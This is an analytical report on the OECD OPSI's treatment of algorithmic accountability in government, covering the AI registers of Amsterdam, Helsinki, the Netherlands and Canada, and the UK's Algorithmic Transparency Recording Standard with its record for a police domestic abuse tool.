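# The OECD Observatory of Public Sector Innovation on algorithmic accountability and transparency in government

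## OPSI and its argument for algorithmic accountability

The Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) is part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which mostly wealthy countries compare and coordinate their policies. OPSI collects new practices from governments around the world, looks for patterns among them and advises officials who want to try something similar. In 2023 it included algorithmic accountability in the first of four leading trends it identified in government. The term covers efforts to make those who build, buy and use algorithms answerable for their effects, for instance when a benefits office uses software to decide whose claim to investigate. OPSI's examples included public registers of AI systems in Amsterdam and Helsinki, a British standard for describing algorithmic tools, and impact assessments and audits in several countries.

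### The observatory and its case library

*Fostering human-centred public services* (Monteiro, 2025) places OPSI in the Innovative, Digital and Open Government Division of the OECD's Public Governance Directorate. OPSI's best-known product is an online library of case studies. According to the OECD's *Case studies archive*, OPSI has run a case study platform since 2014, and in June 2018 it introduced a new version that made cases easier to submit.

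Project teams write the entries about their own innovations. OPSI's staff then check each submission against published criteria and add those that pass to the library. The criteria in the OECD's *Explore what an innovation is* are fairly easy to meet. A project must be new to the organisation that adopts it, even if others have done the same elsewhere. It must have begun to reach users, though a pilot is enough. It must also have some public impact or the potential for it, and a team without data may state the results it expects and how it will measure them later. The OECD's *Criteria for acceptance* advises applicants who find a section of the form difficult to give preliminary information or expected results rather than leave it blank.

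A library entry is therefore more a self-description than an evaluation. Teams whose projects failed have little reason to submit one, and successful teams have had an extra incentive to do so. The Global Government Forum's *OECD calls on governments to submit examples of public sector innovation* (2016) reported that OPSI would invite the makers of the best cases to the World Government Summit, held yearly in Dubai.

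OPSI drew on this collection for the OECD's *Global Trends in Government Innovation 2023* (2023), analysing 1,084 innovations from 94 countries. It combined submitted cases with its own research and interviews with project teams. OPSI worked with the Mohammed Bin Rashid Centre for Government Innovation (MBRCGI), a United Arab Emirates government centre that has been its partner in the series since 2016. OPSI's network of national contact points reviewed the text, and the OECD's Public Governance Committee approved it on 5 April 2023. This approval gives the report official standing, but the foreword does not mention any testing of the projects themselves.

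OPSI took the size of the collection as a sign that innovation had far surpassed the level of earlier years, but the count also depends on who answers the call for submissions. Teams in Brazil submitted 112 cases and teams in Greece 53, which may reflect how widely the invitation circulated there as much as how inventive the two governments were. For the following edition, the OECD explained more fully how it sorted the cases. Analysts began with 82 tags, merged them repeatedly into sets of eight to twelve clusters, and checked the result against an OECD recommendation on public services. This is a more systematic way to classify the cases, but it still relies on the teams' own descriptions.

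A reader can learn from such a collection that a practice exists and, when similar entries arrive from several countries, that it is spreading. The entries are not evidence that the practice works, because nobody compared cities with and without an algorithm register or counted the wrongful decisions that an impact assessment prevented.

### From the 2019 primer to the 2023 trend

OPSI had covered the subject four years earlier in an introduction to AI for public officials. In *Hello, World*, Berryhill, Kok Heang and colleagues (2019) explained how machine learning works, surveyed national AI strategies and gave governments advice under half a dozen headings, one of which covered accountability, trust and fairness. They argued that legal and ethical rules help accountability only if a government explains them clearly to the public and gives outside experts enough information to scrutinise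 what it does. It must also be clear who may decide to deploy a system, who is responsible for each decision and whom that person answers to.

As an example, OPSI reproduced six principles from Etalab, the French prime minister's task force for open data. Under these principles, an agency should tell people when it uses an algorithm, explain in general terms how the algorithm works, and explain an individual result to the person it affects. It should also justify its choice of an algorithm, publish the source code and documentation, and offer a way to contest the outcome.

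Berryhill and colleagues warned in the primer that algorithms that look for benefit fraud could depersonalise services that caseworkers used to provide. They could also create a punitive system that hurts the most vulnerable, who might then struggle to get redress for mistakes. A scandal involving much the same problems later led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021.

By 2023, accountability had moved from a subsection to the title of the first trend in the Global Trends report. OPSI set out its case in the report's opening chapter, the OECD's *New forms of accountability for a new era of government*, which has three themes. The first, algorithmic accountability, is the longest. The second is other kinds of transparency, such as publishing government rules in machine-readable form or listing the sensors in a city's streets, as Amsterdam does in its Sensor Register. The third, which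 has attracted less notice, is the effect of oversight on innovation.

### Four terms and one benefits decision

OPSI took its definition of algorithmic accountability from a joint report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation; the AI Now Institute, an American one; and the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil society groups. The report defines it as ensuring that those who build, procure and use algorithms are "eventually answerable for their impacts". Transparency, explainability and audit all serve that end, but people can easily mistake any of them for accountability itself.

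In a hypothetical case, a city's housing office uses a program that scores benefit claims from 0 to 100 for likely error. A care worker with irregular shifts receives a score of 82, and the office suspends her rent support.

Transparency means that the office publishes, in usable form, that the program exists, what it is for, which data it uses and which department runs it. The care worker can then find out that software played a part in her case, but not why it selected her. Explainability is the ability to give that reason, for example that her income changed in five of the last six months and the program treats such changes as a sign of error.

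The explanation may be accurate even if the rule behind it is bad. To find out whether the rule is bad, someone has to audit the program by examining how the office built, runs and controls it and checking the findings against set criteria. An auditor might sample 2,000 past claims and find that the program flags people with irregular hours three times as often as others, although their claims contain no more errors.

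None of this restores her payments, because accountability also requires somebody to answer for the finding. The head of the housing office has to justify the suspension before a tribunal or the city council, repay what the office withheld, and correct or withdraw the program. A city can publish an excellent description of its software without any official having to do this, and a tribunal can overturn a decision even if nobody outside the office has ever seen the program that produced it.

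Much of the technical difficulty lies in explaining a program's results. Machine learning finds correlations without a theory of why they hold, as Berryhill and colleagues pointed out, and models designed to be explainable can cost more. Leaving the final decision to an official only eases the problem, because the official also needs to understand why the program made its recommendation. OPSI also noted, in both 2019 and 2023, a dispute over whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, obliges organisations to explain automated decisions.

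### The argument of 2023

OPSI started from the view that governments, perhaps more than any other sector, have a higher duty of care to prevent harm from their use of AI. It did not explain why at length, but one reason is that benefits claimants cannot switch to another state the way dissatisfied customers can change banks. OPSI was particularly concerned about "Matthew effects", in which people with advantages gain more of them and people without fall further behind.

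OPSI based its argument mainly on three welfare cases. According to the OECD chapter, authorities in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal used an algorithm and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, many of them vulnerable, of fraud. Hundreds of children were separated from their parents. Australia's "robodebt" scheme matched data to calculate overpayments to welfare recipients and produced 470,000 incorrect debt notices worth EUR 775 million, which led to a Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry. In Serbia, a 2021 law allowed the state to use an algorithm to assess the circumstances of people on social assistance. More than 22,000 people lost benefits without an explanation, and a network of advocacy groups brought legal petitions.

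These cases show that the harm can be large and can fall on people with little power to resist it. They are less useful for working out how to prevent it, because OPSI gave each a sentence or two and did not separate the algorithm's share of the fault from that of the law, the officials or the ministers. Where a harsh law or an official's refusal to listen did much of the damage, publishing a description of the software would have prevented little of it.

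Some governments, including Morocco and at least 17 American cities, had responded by banning government use of facial recognition, although several authorities later backtracked. OPSI preferred safeguards, arguing that human officials are biased too and that algorithms can reproduce their bias systematically. It also saw a gap in the law, because most existing and proposed rules on algorithmic transparency were aimed at companies and left open what public administrations had to do. OPSI placed most hope in one exception, the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal.

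OPSI describes accountability as coming from two directions. One, "from the inside-out", is from other parts of government. Independent oversight bodies examine what ministries and agencies do. The Dutch national auditor had inspected algorithms in use, Chile's Transparency Council was drafting binding instructions for public entities, and Spain had created an agency to supervise AI. Audit institutions from five European countries had jointly written a guide to auditing machine learning. Policy offices set the rules in advance. The British transparency standard, Canada's impact assessment and the city registers all began in such offices.

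Accountability "from the outside-in" comes from what OPSI called the accountability ecosystem, the bodies inside and outside government that can demand answers from it and the relations between them. The Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit convenes independent commissions to examine ethical problems in particular algorithms. AlgorithmWatch investigates automated decisions and their effects on society, and European Digital Rights brings together 47 non-governmental organisations. OPSI also included start-ups that sell tools for monitoring models and detecting bias, and cited the US Department of Defense's choice of one such firm, Arthur. A company that a government pays to check its systems is in a different position from an uninvited campaign group, but OPSI did not dwell on the difference.

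OPSI's main complaint was that governments' efforts on algorithmic accountability were scattered. Governments used different definitions and could not easily compare results or learn from one another, so OPSI wanted shared vocabularies and guiding principles, with room for local adaptation. Its strongest evidence was 2019 research by Young, Katell and Krafft, which found that government employees in some cases did not recognise that the surveillance technologies they regulated relied on algorithms. Even a good register of algorithms will omit such tools, because officials will not know to enter them.

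For the conditions of success OPSI turned again to the joint report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership, which had examined more than 40 initiatives. It listed six:

1. Binding legal frameworks and clear institutional incentives, with pressure from the media and civil society behind them.
2. A clear definition of what the policy governs, in terms that all departments share.
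3. A suitable scope, so that the policy neither misses risky systems nor sweeps in trivial ones.
4. Transparency that is detailed and suits its audience.
5. Public participation as a central aim, with resources and formal procedures to support it.
6. Coordination across sectors and levels of government.

The list is sensible and goes well beyond common terminology. It also shares a weakness with OPSI's library, because the joint report assessed policies' successes and difficulties from the perspective of the people who created them. Claimants and others affected might have ordered the list differently.

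The largest gap OPSI identified was that few initiatives examined algorithms in use. Most dealt with transparency, and many added some assessment of risk. Where reviews did take place, OPSI saw a danger of "audit washing", a term from Goodman and Trehu (2022) for badly designed reviews that miss the real problems and give false assurance. In the housing office, an auditor who checked only whether the documentation was complete could approve the program without looking at whom it flagged. The office would then be harder to challenge, because it could point to a clean audit.

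### Oversight as an obstacle

By contrast, the chapter's third theme is how oversight can discourage innovation. OPSI reported that public servants who talk about innovation complain most often of risk aversion, which they tend to attribute to auditors and oversight agencies. Innovation proceeds by trial and error, but auditors sometimes work as though there had always been a right answer that officials should have known. Officials who expect that kind of review have good reason to leave things as they are.

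OPSI's most developed example of a remedy came from Canada. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which monitors how federal departments manage themselves, began scoring them on innovation as well in its 2022–23 cycle. Departments earn points for committing resources to evidence about new projects, using rigorous comparisons, taking on high-potential projects and letting the evidence inform senior decisions. OPSI conceded that such examples were few. It also left open how auditors could form closer ties with the bodies they examine while remaining independent.

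OPSI wanted more scrutiny of algorithms but worried, in the same chapter, that scrutiny deters officials from trying anything new. These positions are compatible up to a point, because auditors can judge whether an authority ran an experiment responsibly, measured the results and was able to stop, without punishing it merely because the experiment failed. The Canadian scheme tends toward this approach. Berryhill and colleagues had made a related point in 2019, when they observed that delaying AI has its own drawbacks, since existing decisions are unlikely to be completely accurate or unbiased either. But this tolerance is easier to defend for a tool that sorts letters than for one that suspends benefits. When a fraud-detection pilot goes wrong, claimants bear the harm, so the higher duty of care from which OPSI began seems to require strict scrutiny before the pilot starts.

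### The promised further work

OPSI ended its discussion of algorithmic accountability by saying it believed that leading governments were ready to develop a common vocabulary and guiding principles, and that it intended to do more work toward them.

*Global Trends in Government Innovation 2024*, a later report in OPSI's flagship series, was published in December 2024. It draws on nearly 800 cases and identifies five trends in public services, but algorithmic accountability is no longer among them. The report presents AI largely as a way to make services more efficient, as when Italy's social security institute uses it to sort incoming messages. Monteiro also concentrated on public services when presenting OPSI's work in 2025. The OECD's online list of its publications on AI in government includes both Global Trends reports and the 2019 primer, but no OPSI vocabulary or set of principles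 for algorithmic accountability.

Work on the subject did continue elsewhere in the Public Governance Directorate, as part of a broader programme on AI in government. The directorate's first report, the 2024 policy paper *Governing with Artificial Intelligence: Are governments ready?*, covered the benefits and risks of AI in the public sector and how countries were dealing with them. A much larger report under the same main title followed in September 2025. Its acknowledgements describe it as a joint effort across the directorate. The Innovative, Digital and Open Government Division coordinated the work, and Marco Daglio supervised it as acting head of the Digital Government Unit. Daglio had led OPSI when it produced the 2019 primer, and Jamie Berryhill, the primer's first-named author, was one of the three people who managed the 2025 project.

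The OECD's 2025 report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* analyses 200 uses of AI and finds that many government initiatives are stuck at the pilot stage, partly because governments have no good way to measure their impact. About 30% of the uses aim to improve accountability or detect anomalies. These use AI to check on people and transactions, whereas OPSI's concern in 2023 was who oversees AI systems.

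Algorithmic accountability remains in the OECD report as one part of a larger framework. The fourth chapter, *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, sets out a Framework for Trustworthy AI in Government with three pillars. "Enablers" are the things a government needs to use AI, such as data, skills and money. "Guardrails" include laws, transparency, impact assessments, audits and oversight bodies, which make up most of what OPSI had grouped under algorithmic accountability. "Engagement" means involving citizens, civil servants and other countries.

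The OECD also retains the worry from OPSI's third theme and now gives it more prominence. It advises governments to apply guardrails in proportion to the risk, and says they need not apply every guardrail to every use, so as to avoid "risk aversion and inaction". *Adopting and governing AI in government*, a chapter of the OECD's Digital Government Outlook for 2026, builds on the same framework and treats the failure to adopt AI as a risk in itself.

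## The Amsterdam and Helsinki AI registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms or AI systems that an authority uses, with a description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs in September 2020, apparently the first cities in the world to do so. OPSI wrote little about them. The 2023 OECD chapter mentions the two registers in one sentence and adds that nine cities had since worked through the Eurocities network on a transparency standard that builds on them. OPSI's case library appears to contain no fuller entry on either register, so the evidence on what the cities published, and whether it helped anyone, comes from other sources.

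### The launch and the first entries

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their registers together on 28 September 2020, as The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* (2020) reported. VentureBeat reported that the cities presented beta versions at an online policy conference. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), a Dutch government article, dates Amsterdam's register to 2019, but press reports at the time put the launch in 2020.

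Saidot, a Finnish company that sells tools for making AI systems easier to explain, built both registers. Amsterdam Smart City, a local innovation platform, also announced a white paper by Linda van de Fliert, Pasi Rautio and Meeri Haataja to help other governments take their first steps, and Saidot stood to gain if they did. In *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020), Rautio, who managed data and AI projects for Helsinki, gave the city's own reason: the city could use AI widely only if residents trusted it, and openness would strengthen that trust.

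Helsinki's register began with four chatbots, which answered questions about topics such as parking and pregnancy or recommended books, and a system for managing the city library's stock. Amsterdam's began with a parking control system, a program that sorted residents' complaints about public spaces, and an algorithm that ranked reports of illegal holiday rentals. An Amsterdam official said the city's register would eventually include all its algorithms.

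City departments did not have to take part, and the two cities defined AI differently. According to The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities*, Amsterdam counted software that predicts, decides or advises using data analysis, statistics or self-learning. Helsinki also included simpler programs that the public might regard as AI but experts might not. The number of entries in each register is therefore a poor measure of how much AI one city used compared with the other.

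A common template can reduce this problem, and Eurocities, a network of more than 200 larger European cities, published one in January 2023. According to Eurocities' *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Barcelona, Bologna, Brussels, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia developed the template from a model supplied by Amsterdam and Helsinki. It sets out what information a city should collect about each algorithm, and any city may use it free of charge. Almost two years later, in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, a worldwide survey for the Global Partnership on AI, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024) found that four registers from the Eurocities initiative were still under construction.

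### How Amsterdam described its holiday-rental algorithm

Of the eight original entries, the one on holiday rentals had the most obvious consequences for individuals. Amsterdam set up a trial of the algorithm in February 2020, soon after a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined data from several agencies to pick out possible welfare fraudsters. Legal experts said councils could still use algorithms if they were transparent and limited in their approach (DutchNews, 2020). In the same month, Amsterdam had to withdraw €400,000 in holiday-rental fines because the highest Dutch court found them illegal.

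Amsterdam's description of its holiday rental algorithm is now in the national Algorithm Register, under the title *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*. Residents may let a home or houseboat to tourists for at most 30 nights a year and to no more than four people at a time, and they must notify the city. Neighbours and rental platforms report suspected violations. The algorithm estimates how likely each report is to concern an illegal rental, so that the city's limited enforcement staff can start with the most likely ones.

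For this it uses three sets of data:

- From the population register, it takes the occupants' names and dates of birth, and the dates on which they moved to or from the address.
- From the buildings register, it takes details such as the type of home, the number of rooms and the floor area.
- From the city's files on reports and investigations over the past five years, it takes, among other things, whether the person reporting was anonymous, what the inspectors found and why they closed the case.

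The method is a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree puts a case through a series of questions, such as whether the home has more than three rooms, and produces an estimate based on earlier cases with similar answers. The program then averages the trees' estimates. Too many layers of questions would make the trees fit the old cases closely but new ones badly (called overfitting), so the city studied how many layers to allow.

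An official who sees only the average cannot tell why an address ranks high. Amsterdam therefore added a method called SHAP, which divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the pieces of information that went into it:

prediction = average prediction + contribution of item 1 + contribution of item 2 + …

In a made-up case, the average score is 0.30. If an earlier report adds 0.20, the floor area adds 0.15 and the occupants' long residence subtracts 0.05, the address scores 0.60. The official can see that the earlier report mattered most. SHAP does not show whether the report should count that much, because SHAP explains the prediction and not the facts about the home.

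Amsterdam left the decision to its staff. Inspectors do a preliminary investigation and a field visit, then discuss the file with the colleagues who may take a decision. The city acknowledged that the algorithm substantially influences the order in which staff handle reports. To keep them from trusting it too much, the city appointed someone to monitor the algorithm, wrote work instructions and held workshops on the risks.

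The section on risks is less detailed. The city explained that the algorithm may give a report more or less priority than it would otherwise have had, and promised extensive evaluation during a pilot phase. The entry contains no results from that evaluation, so it has no accuracy figure or comparison of errors between groups of residents. The fields for an impact assessment and for the reasons for choosing an algorithm are blank, although the entry links to a further document on housing fraud. The contact listed is a general email address, whereas VentureBeat reported that at its launch in 2020 the register named the person responsible for each algorithm.

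The entry can help a resident whose neighbour has reported her for letting her flat. She can learn from it that the city may have used an algorithm, which kinds of data the algorithm drew on, and that an inspector still had to establish what had happened. She can write to the city, and a journalist or council member could use the same description to ask why the city needs the occupants' dates of birth. But she cannot look up her own score or the SHAP explanation, which only the staff see. In terms of the earlier housing-office example, Amsterdam offered the public transparency but limited explainability to its own officials. She also cannot use the register to check whether the algorithm is often wrong about homes like hers, or to challenge a fine.

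The entry now lists the algorithm as "out of use" but gives no reason or end date, so a resident cannot tell from it whether the algorithm was used in their old case.

### Floridi's praise and "Dutch Comfort"

The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers less than a month after their launch, in an editorial titled "Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service". He thought that public debate about AI dwelt too much on science-fiction dangers, and that the registers presented AI as an ordinary public utility that helps to run a complicated city. He also expected the registers to influence officials, arguing that the mere possibility that "someone may be watching" is enough to improve decisions about what to do with AI. He thought the registers were worthwhile even if incomplete, since cities could easily add more services later.

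Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, disagreed with almost all of this. They counted eight entries across the two registers, none of them on law enforcement or welfare, where algorithms had done the most damage. Because participation was voluntary, they doubted that the cities would ever add the most sensitive uses.

They also pointed out how much a city register omits even when its entries are correct. Amsterdam's register described the city's own parking scanners but not the scanning vehicles that companies operated on the same streets. It included a crowd-monitoring trial but did not mention that the police had tested facial recognition in the same places. In 2021 Amsterdam removed two entries, including the crowd monitor, without a clear explanation.

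Floridi's point about watching holds only if someone has the time and skill to watch. Cath and Jansen observed that this work usually falls to a few overburdened experts, journalists and campaign groups, who had been investigating government algorithms long before the registers existed. They called it "ethics theater" to praise visible but limited transparency without looking at who holds power. Their deeper objection was that a register records systems after officials have decided to use them, so it does not address whether a city should use AI for a task at all.

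That last objection describes registers fairly, but it is a weaker reason not to have them, because people need to know a system exists before they can oppose it. Cath and Jansen called the entries largely uncontentious, which understated what the registers already contained. The holiday-rental algorithm used personal data to decide whose home inspectors should look at first, which is a form of enforcement. Cath and Jansen's doubt about the sensitive uses was a prediction that can be tested against the later history of the two registers.

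### The two registers since then

The prediction was largely wrong in Amsterdam. For a time the city had entries in two registers, and Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found four systems in its own register but 41 under its name in the national one. On 1 January 2025 Amsterdam merged its register into the national one, which reduced its management costs. By June 2026 it had 69 entries there, more than Utrecht with 45 or The Hague with 43, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

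Many of the entries cover subjects that Cath and Jansen had found missing. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* lists a form that can award one kind of benefit automatically, a program that deducts other income from social assistance, a system for finding residents at risk of serious debt, and an analysis of where public order requires cameras. It also lists "Smart check", a tool the city no longer uses, which helped staff decide which applications for social assistance to investigate.

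The quality of the entries varies. Amsterdam completed three kinds of assessment for Smart check. The impact assessment field is empty for a face-comparison tool that the city uses to detect identity fraud when people register, even though the city classed the tool as an "impactful" algorithm. Someone may still have done an assessment, but readers cannot find out.

Helsinki fits Cath and Jansen's description much better. In September 2026 the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* contained nine entries: the library system and eight chatbots, one of them no longer in service. Several of the chatbots follow fixed rules and prepared answers. According to the library entry, the system started in May 2019 and is "still in the deployment phase", which suggests that nobody has revised the text for years. In *Get to know AI Register*, the city nonetheless promises understandable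 and up-to-date information on how algorithms affect people's lives, and mentions several AI pilots across its departments. Helsinki may have few other systems to report, but readers cannot tell from the register whether the list is complete.

Other Finnish authorities have set up their own registers. In February 2026 the national benefits agency, Kela, published one that it says covers every AI application it uses (Kela, 2026). A Helsinki resident who wants to know how algorithms affect her must therefore consult more than one register.

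### From Amsterdam to a national register

The Netherlands instead asked authorities at every level to publish in one place. After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch House of Representatives called for a national Algorithm Register, and the interior ministry involved Amsterdam from the start because of its experience. A national register addresses part of Cath and Jansen's complaint because it can also cover the police and the benefits agencies that operate within a city.

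The register has grown quickly. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena counted 347 systems in 2024. By the register's own figures, it had 1,034 descriptions in July 2025, 1,421 in April 2026 and 1,450 in early June, when 513 organisations had joined. The ministry wants 1,600 descriptions by the end of 2026. At the pace of April and May, just over 20 new descriptions a month, the register would come very close. Joining does not oblige an organisation to publish promptly. By June, Dordrecht and Maastricht had joined but published no descriptions, and Gouda had not joined.

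The total is also a poor measure of completeness, because it includes algorithms that are out of use or still in development, and nobody knows how many algorithms there are altogether. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit provided a partial count in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*. The 70 central government organisations the court surveyed reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, only 5% of which were in the register.

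The organisations did not have to list all their systems, so they had not necessarily been wrong to leave out 95% of them. The total included 167 experimental systems and 141 terminated ones. These exceptions cannot explain the whole gap, because even if all of the roughly 22 registered systems were among the remaining 125 or so, fewer than one in five of those would have been in the register.

The Court's other findings make it harder to rely on organisations to choose which systems matter. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their AI systems, and for 35% of the systems in use they did not know whether performance met expectations. They also assessed risk themselves, which the Court warned gives them an incentive to classify a system as minimal risk to avoid stricter requirements. The register has more than tripled since the 2024 mapping,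 so the 5% figure is probably out of date, but the Court's figures remain the best available outside check on the register.

The ministry has since asked the government's internal audit service to study how consistently organisations complete their entries. The ministry's head of AI and algorithm policy, Suzie Kewal, calls registration "just the starting point" for a discussion of safeguards that might lead to a decision to stop using a system.

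### What registers contain and who uses them

The Dutch difficulties are common elsewhere. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena searched worldwide for online lists that gave at least the name, purpose and responsible body of each system in the executive branch. They found 83, of which 90% were active. National bodies had published 49 of them and regional or local bodies 17. The rest came from universities, civil society groups, companies and supranational bodies. Their report did not need approval from the members of the Global Partnership or the OECD, and it does not represent either organisation's position.

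The United States had 37 of the 75 active registers, largely because a 2020 executive order requires each federal agency to inventory its AI uses. The Netherlands came second with 14. On average, registers by local and regional bodies listed the fewest systems and gave the least information about each, even compared with those compiled by universities and civil society groups outside government. Across all the registers, the most common items were a system's name and a description of what it does, while information about accountability was relatively scarce.

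Even a modest register needs continuing support. A Colombian government dashboard went offline in May 2023 because the government had not renewed a software licence. The mapping shows how widely governments have adopted registers and what the registers contain, but it did not measure whether anyone uses them.

In November 2025 Canada's federal government released a register of 409 systems from 42 of its more than 200 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry, counting basic features and then coding the descriptions for what they revealed about the algorithm, the surrounding bureaucracy and the judgement of the officials involved. About 86% of the systems were for government employees rather than the public. Some 21% used personal information, and 24% of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

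The descriptions tended to present AI as a reliable tool that saves time, and rarely explained how officials learn to interpret its output or recognise its mistakes. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry contains almost nothing on how officers review the flags. Amsterdam's account of its holiday-rental algorithm is considerably better on this point. Das and colleagues also found no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used in processing visa and permit applications, although critics had raised concerns about it for years. The department may have listed it under another name, but someone searching for Chinook would not find it.

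Das and colleagues studied only the text of the register, so they could not determine whether officials lacked training or supervision. One of them did the initial coding and the group settled disagreements by discussion, without calculating how often independent coders would agree. The counts are therefore more reliable than the interpretation. But the main finding is that entries contain much more about the technology than about the people who work with it, and readers can easily check this against the published descriptions.

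The best evidence on use comes from the Netherlands. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people, some from public organisations that compile registers and others from oversight authorities and watchdog groups that might use them. She found that public organisations disclose information selectively, and that neither the watchdogs nor the oversight authorities found the registers useful. Floridi's argument depends on these readers. If they get little out of a register, an ordinary resident is unlikely to get more, though Nieuwenhuizen did not interview residents.

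Part of the difficulty is that one description has to serve very different readers. Rotterdam's municipal auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper on that register, describes it as too technical for laypeople and not technical enough for experts. The paper proposes that a register instead direct each reader to more detailed documents that the city already holds. That would suit an auditor better than a longer entry, provided the city is willing to share the documents.

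Nieuwenhuizen did find a possible benefit inside the organisations. To complete an entry, officials have to find out which algorithms they use, and they may notice risks or missing safeguards as they do so. She called this a potential disciplining effect and concluded that registers were not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". Her doctoral thesis, summarised in Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, also distinguishes informing outsiders from disciplining the organisation. It reports that organisations often improve their algorithmic processes when they have to disclose them.

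This gives some support to Floridi's idea that officials behave better when someone may be watching, even if few people are. But interviews and documents cannot establish how large the effect is. A firmer test would compare similar organisations before and after they had to register their algorithms, and count how many systems they changed or stopped. Amsterdam's register includes several algorithms that the city no longer uses, including those for holiday rentals and illegal subletting, but it does not record whether registering them contributed to the city's decision to stop using them.

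## The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for what a public body should record and publish about an algorithmic tool. The government began with this template, whereas Amsterdam and Helsinki began with a list of systems. One of the two full case studies in OPSI's 2023 chapter covers the ATRS, and its text closely follows an account that the British team had submitted to OPSI's case library.

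### Why the government wanted a standard

In 2020 the government cancelled A-levels, the school-leaving exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. The exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust teachers' proposed grades, and the government abandoned the results within days after pupils protested. The 2023 OECD chapter cites the episode as an example of what can happen when public bodies use algorithms without adequate safeguards. In 2019 the government had asked its advisory body on data and AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to review bias in algorithmic decisions. The review confirmed that such decisions can be biased and seriously affect people's lives, and stressed the need for transparency.

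Problems with the A-level algorithm were unusually easy to notice because pupils received their grades on the same day and could compare them with each other and with their teachers' predictions. People scored one at a time by a police force or benefits office cannot make these comparisons, and may not know that a program was involved.

Some public bodies wanted to be more open but struggled to explain their tools in plain language. The Centre and the government's Central Digital and Data Office therefore worked with BritainThinks, a research firm, to find out what people wanted to know. Over three weeks, they taught a varied group of members of the public how government uses algorithms, discussed what the participants expected to be told about the algorithms, and worked through prototypes with them. The resulting template had two tiers, a short one for everybody and a long one for specialists.

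### What goes into a record

Tier 1 explains briefly how and why an authority uses a tool and where to find out more. The guidance for public bodies, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), recommends answers of no more than a couple of sentences each. Tier 2 is for readers such as journalists, campaign groups, researchers and other public bodies. In the version OPSI described, it has five parts:

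1. Responsibility: the organisation, team and senior official in charge, and any outside supplier.
2. Description and rationale: what the tool does, why the authority wants it and which alternatives it considered.
3. Decision process and oversight: how staff use the output, what training they need and how people can appeal.
4. Technical details and data: where the data come from, how the authority stores them and who has access.
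5. Risks and assessments: what could go wrong, what the authority is doing about it and which impact assessments it has carried out.

The first version came out in November 2021, and the government has revised the template several times since. In March 2024, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) announced a clearer separation between information about models and datasets, and a new online repository. Version 4, released in May 2025, also distinguishes the data used to develop a tool from the data it processes in daily use. This helps readers notice, for example, that a tool developed on one city's records is now scoring people in another. The new version also works better for purchased products and large language models, which a department has not trained itself. In the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template*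 (2021), Tier 2 now fills eight sheets.

### The record for a domestic abuse tool

One of the first six records concerns DARAT, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool, which two police forces in southern England were developing. OPSI cited it as an example of the accurate information that people could now find. When someone reports domestic abuse, a supervising officer grades the risk of further harm, and the police use the grade to decide whom to protect first. Officers had been relying on DASH, a set of 27 questions, and DARAT would also give the supervisor a prediction.

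Hampshire and Thames Valley Police first published the record in October 2022, and the version in the current repository dates from February 2024. Its Tier 1 description is six paragraphs long instead of the recommended couple of sentences. The description makes clear that the tool is still in development and that officers do not use it for decisions. But it calls DASH the "previous" tool, which could lead a hurried reader to think that DARAT had already replaced it.

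The part on responsibility is precise enough that a journalist would know whom to ask. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police name the team, the detective chief inspector in charge and the outside consultant who leads the technical work, and they explain the consultant's access to police data.

According to the description, DARAT is a random forest, the same method as in Amsterdam's holiday-rental algorithm. It grades each incident by what it predicts for the following year. "Standard" means no further domestic offending, "medium" means some, and "high" means an offence involving serious harm or the risk of it. The forces refer to an appendix for the list of high-risk offences, but the page does not include it, so readers cannot see the exact boundary between medium and high.

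Unlike Amsterdam, the forces give performance figures. DASH graded 46.83% of incidents correctly, and an early version of DARAT did 20 percentage points better, or about 67%. The comparison somewhat favours DARAT, because the forces judged both tools by outcomes they had defined for DARAT, and DASH was not designed to make predictions.

They also report that DARAT was nearly three times as sensitive as DASH to high-harm cases, but they don't give DASH's sensitivity. If DASH had identified 10 of every 100 incidents that were followed by serious harm, DARAT would identify almost 30 and miss more than 70. If DASH had identified 30, DARAT would identify almost 90. A police chief would probably want to know which is closer to the truth before relying on the tool.

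The record's account of the decision process mostly describes plans. The supervisor would see the prediction and the kinds of data behind it, and make the final decision. Officers would probably need stronger evidence to lower DARAT's grade than to raise it, a sensible precaution when a missed case could end in death. The forces had not yet designed the training or a way to appeal.

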